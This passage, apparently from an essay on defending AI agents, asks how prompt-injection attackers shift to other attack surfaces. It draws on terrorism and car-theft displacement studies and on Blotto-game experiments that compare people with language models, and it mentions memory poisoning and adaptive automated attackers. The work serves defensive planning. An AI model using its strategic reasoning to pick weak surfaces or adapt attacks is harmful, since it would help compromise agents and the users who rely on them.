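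Because the web scans search public pages for known phrases, they also miss poisoned memories, injections in private email, and persuasive text that contains no command. The number of injections is a poor measure of the damage, since one capable thief can do more harm than thousands of pranksters. A lab also doesn't need most attackers to adapt before it plans for those who do, since the threshold in the running example was only about 11%.

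### Displacement in terrorism and crime

Researchers outside AI have been able to compare attacks before and after a new defense. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how the number of each kind of attack changed after a new policy. Its statistical model allowed the different kinds of attack to influence one another. After airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, skyjackings fell and other hostage-taking, such as kidnapping, increased.

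*The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State* (Mathews and Lowenberg, 2012) cites this result as evidence that terrorists respond to incentives. It also cites a later study by Brandt and Sandler, which found that terrorists attacked businesses and private individuals more often as governments and armies became better protected.

These studies count attacks, so they don't show whether the same groups changed their methods or some groups gave up skyjacking while others took up kidnapping. The difference may not matter much to a lab planning its defenses, because the attacks move to another surface in either case. It matters more for predicting how quickly they will move.

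Car theft offers a more direct comparison. New cars in Britain came with steering locks from 1971, but most older cars had none. *Crime as Opportunity* (Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, 1976) found that new cars fell from about 21% of cars stolen in London in 1969 to about 5% in 1973. But thefts of older cars rose. West Germany required locks on all cars, old and new, in the 1960s, and car theft fell overall. Fitting locks only to new cars resembles hardening one attack surface, while requiring them on all cars resembles adding a layer of defense that all surfaces share.

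But displacement is far from universal. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better lighting and security cameras. Of 574 observations, 26% showed some displacement, and 27% showed the opposite, with crime also falling in places or categories that the measure hadn't targeted. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare them, the crime displaced nearby tended to be less than the crime prevented.

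The 26% is a share of observations, not the share of criminals who moved, so it doesn't measure how many attackers adapt. But it is evidence against assuming that every blocked attack reappears elsewhere. Many criminals act on an opportunity close to home and stop when it disappears. Displacement is probably more common in attacks on AI agents than in street crime, because attackers don't have to travel and can often try nearly the same text on another application. But a prankster whose injection stops working has little reason to learn how to poison training data.

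### People and language models in Blotto games

Laboratory experiments remove most of the uncertainty about what attackers know and want. In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2013) had people with unequal budgets play for money. When the larger commitment always won a battlefield, the weaker players tended to abandon some battlefields at random and concentrate on the rest, while the stronger players covered all of them with varying amounts. When a larger commitment only improved the odds, both sides tended to divide their budgets evenly across the battlefields. Both results broadly match the theory.

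With budgets of 200 and 120, for example, the theory predicts that the weaker side should leave each battlefield empty 40% of the time in the first version and win 30% of battlefields on average. In the second version, it should win 37.5%. A weak attacker therefore does better when chance affects each contest, as it does in attacks on language models.

Attackers in the weakest-link experiments by Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta departed further from the theory. They concentrated on a single target, a mistake that helps the defender. Suppose the attacker's total effort equals the effort the defender has placed on each of three surfaces, and each side's chance of winning a surface equals its share of the effort there. Attacking one surface succeeds 50% of the time, while dividing the effort equally among all three gives a 25% chance on each and a 58% chance of breaching at least one.

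Defenders make mistakes too. Mathews and Lowenberg cite experiments by Cadigan and Schmitt in which players overspent on deterrence when it pushed attacks onto others, as in the "security race" that Bier describes.

Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) write in *Not Yet* that earlier evidence is mixed on whether people play Blotto as the theory predicts. They held three tournaments in which each player divided 100 campaign trips among nine states and won a match by carrying more states than the opponent. Every entry played every other entry once. More than 200 people entered, competing for signed books and a lunch with the researchers. The first tournament had only human entries, the second added a few from language models, and the third had 207 of each.

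People took all of the top ten places in every tournament. About half of the human entries put more than 11 trips into exactly five states and left the other four weak. Most of the best ones kept at least one trip in each weak state, which was enough to win it from an opponent who had sent none. Language models divided the trips almost equally more often than people did (27% of entries compared with 7% in the third tournament).

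Both groups played far from the equilibrium strategy. Against opponents who played that strategy, no entry could expect to win more than half its matches. The winner of the first tournament won 81%, and the winner of the third won 86%. A player who can predict opponents' common mistakes therefore gains a great deal, even without knowing what any one opponent will do. An attacker could gain in the same way against labs that all divide their effort by the same rule of thumb.

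The human lead is also smaller than the top ten suggests. In the published scores for the third tournament, the average human entry earned about 238 of a possible 413 points, and the average language model entry earned about 175. But the model average includes very small models as well as the best of autumn 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294 points, and Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3 also beat the human average. Models have improved a lot since then, so a lab shouldn't count on automated attackers being poor strategists.

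People hardly changed their entries between tournaments, even though they knew the opponents would be different. But they submitted all three on one form, so they had no results to learn from. In the control experiment by Jain and colleagues, the attacking models always failed when they couldn't see what had happened before. Attackers may therefore adapt much more to what they observe when they probe an agent than to what a lab tells them about its defenses.
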